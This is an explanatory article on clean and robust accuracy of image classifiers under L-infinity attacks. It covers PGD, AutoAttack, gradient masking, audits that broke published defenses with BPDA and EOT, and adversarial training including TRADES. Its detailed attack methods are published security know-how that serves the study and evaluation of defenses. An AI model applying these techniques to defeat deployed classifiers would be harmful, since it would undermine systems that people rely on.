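# Clean Accuracy and L-infinity Adversarial Robustness Across Defense Families

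## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the L-infinity threat model

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which an image classifier still gives the right label after an attacker makes small, deliberate changes to a picture. An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values, computes a score for each label on a fixed list (such as "cat" or "truck") and returns the label with the highest score. Engineers train it on labeled pictures and test it on separate ones, which for a long time were all unaltered. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that such tests miss errors an attacker can cause. By maximizing a network's prediction error, they computed a barely perceptible pattern that made the network mislabel a picture when added to it. The same pattern could also fool a second network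 trained on a different part of the dataset.

Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. The usual illustration, also used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a photograph of a panda that the network labels correctly, shown with a copy that looks identical to people but gets a different label. The idea is older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces it to 2004 work on linear spam filters.

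### What the attacker may do

A claim that a network is robust to "small changes" is too vague to test. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask anyone who proposes a defense to state a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Without one, they argue, either no experiment could disprove the defense or a trivial one would, because an attacker with no limits could replace an image of a cat with one of a truck or corrupt the network's weights.

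Most of this literature assumes an attacker who wants any wrong label. A targeted attack, which must produce one particular wrong label, is harder. The attacker also has full knowledge of the network, its weights and any defense, which makes the attack white-box. Carlini and colleagues defend the assumption of full knowledge with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a designer should never rely on the secrecy of the method.

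The L-infinity norm, the size of the largest change to any single value, is the usual way to measure and limit the changes. If x is the original image, x' the altered one and ε (epsilon) the budget, then every value of x' must lie within ε of the matching value of x. The images that meet this limit form the L-infinity ball around x, which is shaped like a box. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example by three conditions: the classifier gives x' a wrong label, x' lies within ε of x, and x' is a valid image, with no value below the darkest or above the brightest level.

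The standard budget on small color images is 8/255. Image files typically store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and classifiers usually receive these numbers rescaled to between 0 and 1, so 8/255 is eight steps on the original scale, or about 0.031 after rescaling. Some papers write it as ε = 8 and others as 0.031. A red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, and a red value of 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0. A pixel's red, green and blue values can change separately, so a mid-gray pixel of (128, 128, 128) can become (136, 120, 136), a gray with a faint magenta cast.

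An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such values, and the attacker may change all of them at once, raising some and lowering others. Even if values can change only in whole steps, each one away from the ends of the scale has 17 permitted settings. This gives about 10^3780 permitted images around a single photograph, too many to check one by one.

An L-infinity budget of eight steps, or 8/255 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, lies between a single step, which can already change a classifier's label, and 0.5, above which an attacker can erase the image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observe that an 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller changes. They nevertheless changed a large network's label for a photograph by adding a pattern the size of a single step.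 Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that a budget above 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image uniformly gray, so that neither a classifier nor a person can tell what it showed.

The L-infinity ball is only a proxy for visual similarity. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking unchanged but changes pixel values along every sharp edge by far more than 8/255. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the norm ball "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". Carlini and colleagues call the model highly limited, but argue for keeping it because a defense that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail outside it too, even though robustness inside the ball does not guarantee robustness against a realistic attacker.

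### The two accuracies

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that an undefended WideResNet-28-10 network, trained only on clean images, has a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 0% at a budget of 8/255.

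Robust accuracy would ideally be the share of images for which no permitted change produces a wrong label. Nobody can test every permitted change, so evaluators run the strongest attacks they have and measure the share of images still classified correctly. Salvatore and colleagues note that this gives an upper bound on the true figure, because a stronger attack may exist. A certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no permitted change alters the label, would guarantee robustness for a given image, but such proofs tend to be loose for networks of useful size.

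Robust accuracy has to be reported with the attack used to measure it, because the same network can score very differently under different attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks and tested it at a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 56.1% under a one-step attack. Under projected gradient descent (PGD), which raises the classifier's error in small steps while staying inside the budget, its accuracy was 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty. When the researchers instead computed the seven-step attack on a separate copy of the network, trained on clean images, the original network classified 86.0% of the altered images correctly. Croce and Hein found a larger gap in a published defense with 93.52% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 89.48% under one version of PGD and 0.00% under another, which differed mainly in the measure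 of error it was designed to raise.

Robust accuracy also depends heavily on the perturbation budget. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) tests one network at several L-infinity budgets on CIFAR-10. The network labeled 92.08% of the images correctly with no perturbation, 86.44% at 1/255, 80.44% at 2/255, 66.69% at 4/255 and 43.45% at 8/255. Reporting "80% robust accuracy" for this network without stating the budget would be accurate but would mislead nearly all readers. The budget also specifies a norm. Some papers limit the L2 norm instead, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, usually to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an L2 norm of about 1.74, so scores under the two limits are not comparable.

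CIFAR-10 has 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but 100 classes, some as similar as maple, oak and willow. ImageNet, the dataset used in the annual contest described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng et al., 2014), has more than 1.2 million much larger photographs in 1,000 categories, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016). The customary budget on ImageNet is 4/255.

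*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports average clean and robust accuracy for the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks trained to withstand attack. Both averages vary greatly with the dataset. All the models were tested with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks.

| Dataset and L-infinity budget | Accuracy of pure guessing | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
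|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 10% | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 1% | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 0.1% | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

These averages cover years of work and include weak early models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey reaches 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy.

Because attacks take a lot of computation, some evaluations use only part of the test set. *MANI-Pure* (2025), whose method appears at the end of this section, uses 512 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. At a robust accuracy near 50%, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points on 512 images, against 0.5 on the full 10,000. Bunzel's main complaint is that papers on robustness nearly always report a defended network's clean accuracy but seldom that of an undefended network of the same design. Without that baseline, a reader cannot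 tell whether a defended network with 84% clean accuracy has lost two points or ten.

### Why many tiny changes add up

A change too faint to notice can reverse a classifier's confident answer. This happens even with a linear classifier, the simplest kind, for which the worst possible perturbation can be calculated exactly. If the image is a list x of n values and the classifier has a list w of n weights, its score is w·x, the sum of each value times its weight. The classifier assigns one label when the score is positive and the other when it is negative.

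Suppose the attacker adds a change δ (delta) to the image, with no entry larger than ε in size. The new score is w·x + w·δ, so the attacker controls only w·δ, the sum of the products w_i δ_i. Each product involves a different entry of δ, and the attacker can therefore treat each one separately. To push the score up as far as possible, the attacker sets δ_i to +ε where the weight is positive and to −ε where it is negative, so that every product equals ε times the absolute value of the weight. Nothing larger is possible within the budget. The worst perturbation is thus ε times the pattern of signs of w, and it shifts the score by

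ε × (|w_1| + |w_2| + ... + |w_n|) = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. To push the score down, the attacker reverses every sign.

A linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) gives the image x = (0.2, 0.3, 0.4) a score of 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the label is positive. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker lowers the first value, raises the second and lowers the third, which gives (0.1, 0.4, 0.3). The score falls to 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.15 = −0.05, and the label flips. The score has shifted by 0.35, which is 0.1 times the L1 norm of w, 3.5. Raising all three values by 0.1 is an equally large change in L-infinity norm, but it would have raised the score by only 0.15 and left the label unchanged.

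If a linear classifier takes a CIFAR-10 image, it has 3,072 weights, one for each input value. Suppose each weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and an attacker can change each input value by up to 8/255. Changing one value by the full amount moves the score by about 0.0003, while changing all 3,072 in the right directions moves it by 0.96. If a coin flip decides whether each value rises or falls by 8/255, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.017, some 55 times less. That factor is the square root of 3,072, so it grows with the size of the image. For n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, Goodfellow and colleagues give the attacker's shift as εmn, which grows in proportion to n while the largest change to any input stays at ε.

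The robust accuracy of a linear classifier can be computed without searching for attacks. An image is classified correctly under every allowed perturbation exactly when its score lies on the correct side of zero by more than ε‖w‖₁, and robust accuracy is the share of test images that meet this condition. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset of scanned digits. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% at a perturbation budget of ε = 0.25. That budget is large, but nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the altered digits.

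Near a given image, a deep network can be treated as approximately linear, with the gradient of the error (how fast the error rises as each pixel value changes) in place of w. The fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack in the measurements above, uses this approximation and moves every value by ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient. On MNIST, again at 0.25, it made a small neural network mislabel 89.4% of the digits. Training the same kind of network on images with random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, as the cancellation argument suggests.

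Researchers disagree about how literally to take the linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of images into regions and apply one linear rule within each. If the explanation were exact, an image and its adversarial copy would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path between them crosses many regions, more than a path in a random direction does. The accumulation of small effects still explains why such a crude attack works so often, but the crossings are a reason for stronger attacks to recompute the gradient at each step.

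Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation in place of the linear one. They estimated the dimension of the set of all inputs that an undefended CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a given class. The estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with 10 to 20 for natural images of that class. A set with nearly the full dimension of the input space passes close to every image, including images of other classes. In a comparison of 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy, which fits the hypothesis but doesn't show which causes the other.

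In the linear formula, the damage depends on the weights and on the perturbation that reaches them, so a defender can try to change either. One strategy changes how the network is trained, mainly through adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has altered to fool it. NIST notes that this usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. The other strategy changes the network's input. A defender may blur or compress the picture, encode its pixel values differently, describe it with a few learned patterns, or have a generative model rebuild it before classification. *MANI-Pure* uses the last method, leaving the classifier's weights unchanged and cleaning the picture with a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into images step by step. Defenders can combine the two strategies. In either case, the budget applies to the original picture, before any processing,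 and the white-box attacker knows both the processing and the network.

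## How attacks measure a defense, and how a defense can mislead them

Most published robust accuracy figures come from projected gradient descent (PGD) or an attack derived from it. PGD repeats the fast gradient sign step many times at a smaller step size, recomputing the gradient before each step.

### Projected gradient descent

The attacker starts from the original image or, more often, from a random point inside the L-infinity ball around it, and then repeats one update:

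x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

L is the loss, which measures the network's error against the true label y. ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. Under an L-infinity limit, the projection clips each value separately.

With a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, an attack might change a red value of 100 to 105 at its random start. If the gradient for this value is positive, the first step raises it to 107. If the gradient stays positive, the second step gives 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the gradient then turns negative, the next step lowers the value to 106.

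The attacker has to choose the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts from new random points. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against seven steps of size 2 at a budget of 8, which can move a value by at most 14, slightly less than the full width of its allowed range, 16. With restarts, an image counts as correctly classified only if the network labels it correctly after every run. On their MNIST network, at a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps and 91.8% after one run of 100 steps. With twenty runs, it was 90.4% at 40 steps and 89.3% at 100 steps.

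Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single test images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that networks that resist PGD will resist any attack that uses only gradients. The conjecture has held up fairly well for networks with informative gradients, and much less well for networks without them.

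Adding steps does not always make an attack stronger. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss stops rising after a few steps, often at a poor value. The loss curve also does not show how robust a network is. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) ran 20-step PGD on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grayscale clothing images. Adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracy had similar average loss curves. The step at which the predicted label first changed separated them better.

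### Cross-entropy and margin loss

PGD can raise any loss, and the choice matters. A classifier's last layer gives each label i a raw score z_i, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). The usual loss is cross-entropy:

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j e^(z_j)

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i. As p_y, the predicted probability of the correct label, approaches 1, every other p_i approaches 0 and the gradient shrinks.

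Suppose the logits of three labels are 10, 8 and 1, and the first label is correct. Its probability is 88%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the label the network gives any image, but the correct label now leads by 200, and the runner-up has a probability of about 10^−87. The 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks cannot store a positive number smaller than about 10^−45, so the computer rounds this probability to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD stays where it started.

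Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defense in nearly this condition. It had 81.30% clean accuracy and appeared to keep 79.67% under a cross-entropy attack, but an attack with a different loss reduced its accuracy to 41.16%. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD far more effective.

The margin loss, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced for their own attacks, avoids the probabilities altogether:

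CW = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

The margin loss is positive exactly when the network gives a wrong label. In the example it is −2, and its gradient does not fade as confidence grows. On a network without such problems, the two losses give similar results. Mądry and colleagues measured 46.8% accuracy with 30 steps on the margin loss, one point more than with 20 steps on cross-entropy. The margin loss still changes with the scale of the logits, so an extreme scale can in principle make it fail too. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits and call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In the example, DLR is −2/9, or −0.22, before and after the logits are multiplied by 100. Across 43 defended models, the same attack left an average accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR.

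### AutoAttack

AutoAttack came out of these findings. Croce and Hein wanted a test that needs no tuning, and they combined four attacks with fixed settings:

1. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with 100 steps. The step size starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints the algorithm halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled. It then resumes from the best point so far.
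2. Auto-PGD on a targeted version of DLR, run nine times, each time toward a different wrong label.
3. FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, again with nine targets.
4. Square Attack, a random search of up to 5,000 queries that sees only the network's scores and uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 models from published defenses and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one, where the difference was 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The network of Mądry and colleagues went from a published 47.04% to 44.04%. Using several attacks matters because each one fails badly on some model. On their worst models, cross-entropy Auto-PGD left accuracy 89 points higher than the best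 attack did, Square Attack 70 points higher and FAB 59 points higher. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses the same four attacks in its evaluation.

Implementations of the same attack can differ greatly in strength. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks under the same limit on computation. It scored each attack by how close it came, over a range of perturbation budgets, to the best result from all the attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. The paper attributes such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

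### Gradient masking

PGD and three of AutoAttack's four parts follow gradients. A defense with gradient masking makes those gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defense's design, and distinguishes three forms.

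Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. If a defense rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, although a large enough change to the input still moves the output. Numerical instability can also shatter gradients. One defense passed its outputs through log(exp(y)), which mathematically returns y unchanged but gives unstable gradients on a computer. The defense failed when Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues removed this function in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Gradients can also shatter by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in networks trained on voting data, because the networks had become so confident that floating-point arithmetic failed.

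Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with shattered gradients. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the image through the network, and a backward pass, which works back from the loss to the pixels. The attacker runs the real defense on the forward pass and substitutes a smooth function for it on the backward pass. If a front end g returns something close to its input, as rounding and compression do, the simplest substitute is the identity, which returns its input unchanged:

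∇f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇f(x) at x = g(x̂)

In BPDA, the attacker applies the front end, computes the classifier's gradient at the processed image and uses it to change the original image. This gradient is slightly inaccurate for the original image, so BPDA often needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that using the front end's substitute in both the forward and backward passes was useless against one defense and many times less effective against another, because the attack then targets a different classifier.

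Random gradients, which Athalye and colleagues call stochastic, arise when a defense makes a random choice for each input, such as resizing the picture by a random amount. A gradient from one draw is partly noise, and a perturbation fitted to that draw may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws:

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ_i ∇f(t_i(x))

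Averaging 20 independent draws reduces the noise by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20, but makes each step take 20 times as much computation.

Defenses that run many computations in sequence, such as purification, can cause vanishing or exploding gradients. If each of 100 stages multiplies the gradient by 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size; at 1.1 per stage, it grows nearly 14,000-fold. BPDA can bypass the whole chain. Athalye and colleagues also describe reparameterization, in which the attacker searches only among images that the defense leaves unchanged. For example, if the defense replaces each image with the nearest one a generator can produce, the attacker searches only the generator's images.

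A non-differentiable defense can still be robust, and comparing attacks can help show this. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defenses that compress and reconstruct images. One withstood attacks that used gradients taken through the defense but collapsed under BPDA and black-box attacks. Another, with more realistic reconstructions, lost little accuracy under adaptive attacks, and attacks using its true gradients were usually the strongest or close to it.

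Standard AutoAttack includes neither BPDA nor EOT. It differentiates the model as given, so a staircase function in the front end leaves only the gradient-free Square Attack working normally. Randomness in the defense also hinders Square Attack, because a change that helped on one query may not help on the next. FAB stops at the boundary between two labels, where a small random shift can restore the correct label. For randomized defenses, Croce and Hein dropped FAB, averaged 20 gradients per step and tested each Square Attack change over 20 runs. The modified ensemble gave a lower accuracy than the published figure in all nine of their tests, by more than 10 points in seven.

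Purification with diffusion models is even harder to evaluate. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure on these defenses to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness, and *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) finds that PGD with EOT succeeds more often. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), public leaderboards responded by barring defenses with non-differentiable or random parts. Many input transformations therefore have no leaderboard score, and estimates of their robustness depend on whichever attacks their authors or critics ran.

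### Warning signs

Masking often shows up when an evaluator compares two attacks of which one ought to be stronger. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur:

- An attack without gradients beats one with them, or adversarial examples transferred from another network beat a direct white-box attack. A white-box attacker can run either of those attacks too, so the best white-box result cannot be worse. On one network in Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack left 20.44% accuracy and cross-entropy Auto-PGD left 39.99%.
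- A one-step attack beats an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative search is stuck.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every image allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, the results of Auto-PGD on one network did not move steadily in one direction as the budget grew.
- Accuracy stays above zero at an enormous budget, although the attacker could then replace the whole picture. Tramèr and colleagues saw this sign in the original tests of a generative classifier, where attacks at a budget of 0.5 on MNIST did not bring accuracy to zero.
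- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points in the ball, finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.

Carlini and colleagues add that doubling the number of steps should not help an attack that has converged. They recommend comparing attacks image by image, since averages don't show the images on which only the weaker attack succeeds. They also caution that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, so a defense can pass every test and still be useless.

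### The 2018 and 2020 audits

Athalye and colleagues applied BPDA, EOT and reparameterization to nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, all of which had claims of white-box robustness but no proofs. Seven relied on gradient masking. The attacks fully circumvented six of these, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly circumvented the seventh.

| Defense | Form of masking | How the audit got past it |
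|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding of pixel values | Shattered | BPDA |
| Image transformations such as JPEG compression and quilting | Shattered, some also random | BPDA and EOT |
| Detector based on distances to neighboring inputs | Shattered | Adversarial examples with high confidence |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | EOT |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | EOT |
| PixelDefend (purification) | Vanishing or exploding | BPDA |
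| Defense-GAN (purification) | Vanishing or exploding | BPDA, with partial success |
| Adversarial training | None | Kept 47% on CIFAR-10 at 0.031 |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | Kept 15% on CIFAR-10 at 0.015 |

Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units inside the network, appeared more robust than it was because the original test used only a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged 10 gradients at each of many steps and reduced accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

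The adversarial training paper had already included checks for all the warning signs, and the new attacks did not contradict its claims. The defense in the last row of the table does not rely on masking but is still weak compared with ordinary adversarial training, which keeps over 70% accuracy at 0.015. Only four of the nine papers had complete public code at the time. Carlini and colleagues, who included two members of the audit team, report that rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as attacking them.

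The audit clearly changed how researchers tested defenses. Tramèr and colleagues found that the share of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined 13 defenses from three leading conferences and circumvented every one without new techniques. The original authors had often reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defense without asking what their own defense required.

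One of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Even changes to the image of less than 0.1% alter which values survive, so the loss jumps erratically. The paper claimed 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with adversarial training added, based on gradient attacks of only 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone keeps well over 40%, so adding the defense had removed most of its benefit. AutoAttack measured 18.50% on a network with the same defense, which is a far better estimate than the published one but still much too high.

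A second defense showed no warning signs in its original tests. It added random noise to each input and rejected the input if the logits shifted too much. Its reported detection rate was 71.4%, including against attacks with EOT. But the usual loss favors examples with abnormally high confidence, which the detector catches. Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD to match the logits of an ordinary image from another class. Detection fell to 17%, and to zero once they applied EOT to this new objective. Better gradients alone could not have produced that result, because the original attack optimized the wrong objective.

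### Evaluation since 2025

AutoAttack has the same weakness. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests a defense that gives a ten-class network ten extra "dummy" outputs, one paired with each real label. Training pushes adversarial pictures of cats toward the dummy cat output, which the defense counts as "cat". An attack that lowers only the real cat score therefore moves the picture to the dummy output, and the defense still answers "cat". DAWA lowers both scores at once, adjusting their weights as it runs. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 58.61% under AutoAttack and 29.52% under DAWA. This defense doesn't require randomness or non-differentiable components, so a smooth, deterministic defense can also need its own attack.

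Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested this by giving AI agents the paper and code of a defense and asking for adversarial examples. On 24 defenses rewritten as teaching exercises, one agent reached a 75% success rate. On 51 original implementations, the same agent reached 13% and the best agent 21%. The agents used models from early 2025 or before, so these results are weak evidence of what an agent could do in late 2026. According to the benchmark paper, later analysis has shown over thirty published defenses to be ineffective.

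## Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the best-known defense whose claims held up in the 2018 audit, and most networks on the RobustBench leaderboard use it. At every training step, an attack creates new altered versions of the images, and the network learns to label them correctly.

### The min-max objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ (theta) that make the average loss on the training images as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the largest loss an attacker can cause within the budget:

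min_θ E_{(x,y)} [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images x with their labels y, and δ is the perturbation. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training. If training could bring this value close to zero, the loss would be small for every permitted perturbation, so none would fool the network. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with PGD, and the trained network must still be tested against stronger attacks.

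One training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of labeled images and shift each one to a random point in its L-infinity ball.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image to raise its loss.
3. Hold the perturbed images fixed, compute how the loss on them changes with each weight, and move the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.
4. Discard the perturbations and take the next batch. The weights have changed, so the old perturbations are out of date.

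Training uses each image many times, with a new random start each time, so Mądry and colleagues saw no need for several restarts within a step.

One step of adversarial training is enough to make the linear classifier from the first section, with weights (2, −1, 0.5), robust on the example image. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker changed the image from (0.2, 0.3, 0.4) to (0.1, 0.4, 0.3), which lowered its score from 0.3 to −0.05. Suppose the correct label is positive and the loss is log(1 + e^(−score)). The loss is 0.55 on the original image and 0.72 on the altered one, and adversarial training updates the weights to reduce the latter. With a learning rate of 1, the update adds 0.51 times the altered image to the weights, which become roughly (2.05, −0.80, 0.65). The score of the original image rises to 0.43. The attacker can still lower it by 0.35, but that leaves 0.08, so no permitted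 change can flip the predicted label.

The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, even though the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions: the gradient at the inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the outer objective. Adversarial training doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, because many network units are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments, in which the loss on perturbed training images fell steadily.

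"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) reports that adversarial training lowered a CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3% and raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD from near zero to 45.8%. On MNIST, the same method lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points, from 99.2% to 98.8%. Later CIFAR-10 networks have improved on both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

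### The computing cost

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass, so training with the seven-step attack of Mądry and colleagues takes eight such rounds per weight update, compared with one in ordinary training. An attack step takes somewhat less computation than a full training step because it needs gradients only for the pixels, not the weights. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training iteration with the common ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a regular one. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, estimate that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

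Training against the one-step fast gradient sign attack is an obvious way to reduce computation. Mądry and colleagues tried this with perturbations of up to 8 and got networks with poor clean accuracy and no resistance to PGD. Later work named one form of this failure catastrophic overfitting. Within a few epochs, accuracy under PGD collapses to nearly 0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack rises sharply, sometimes above clean accuracy.

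Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attribute the collapse to the fixed step length. If every training perturbation has the same size, the network can lower its loss at that distance from the image and leave the rest of the ball undefended. One of their collapsed networks, trained at 8/255, resisted the one-step attack at 6/255 but failed at 2/255. Their method compares the pixel gradients before and after the attack step, and the weight update provides the second gradient with almost no extra computation. If the two point in similar directions, the loss is nearly linear and a long step is safe; otherwise the method shortens the step for the next batch. It also draws a separate random step length for each pixel value.

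On CIFAR-10 this method used the longest permitted step almost throughout, so there was little to correct. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it reached 84.88% clean accuracy and 35.54% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Plain one-step training reached 36.54% and 0.42%, and a popular variant with extra random noise reached 74.86% and 1.90%. A low-compute method that is safe on CIFAR-10 can therefore fail on other images.

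Catastrophic overfitting remains a risk even on CIFAR-10. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the strongest one-step recipe collapsed in half of its runs. With a safeguard added, all four runs succeeded, and a ResNet-18, a small network by current standards, kept 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Only a multi-step method that used several times as much compute did better in that comparison.

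### TRADES

The objective of Mądry and colleagues has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues built one in. They split the robust error, the share of images on which an attack succeeds, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unmodified images that the network gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change can move across a decision boundary. For the 2017 CIFAR-10 network under 20-step PGD, the natural error was 12.7% and the boundary error was 41.5%, for a total robust error of 54.2%.

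Counts of errors jump from one value to another and give no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with smooth losses. They called the method TRADES. In the form now in general use, its objective is

min_θ E_{(x,y)} [ CE(p(x), y) + β · max_{x'} KL( p(x) ‖ p(x') ) ]

Here p(x) is the list of label probabilities for the original image, p(x') is the list for an altered image within the budget, and β (beta) is the weight, which the original paper writes as 1/λ.

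The accuracy term, CE(p(x), y), is the cross-entropy loss on the unmodified image. Mądry and colleagues' objective has no such term because it computes every loss on a perturbed image.

The stability term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_i p_i(x) log( p_i(x) / p_i(x') ), which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they diverge. It penalizes any change in the network's output inside the ball, which pushes decision boundaries away from the training images. It does not depend on the true label y, so if a network confidently classifies a frog as a truck both before and after the attack, the stability term is near zero while the accuracy term is large.

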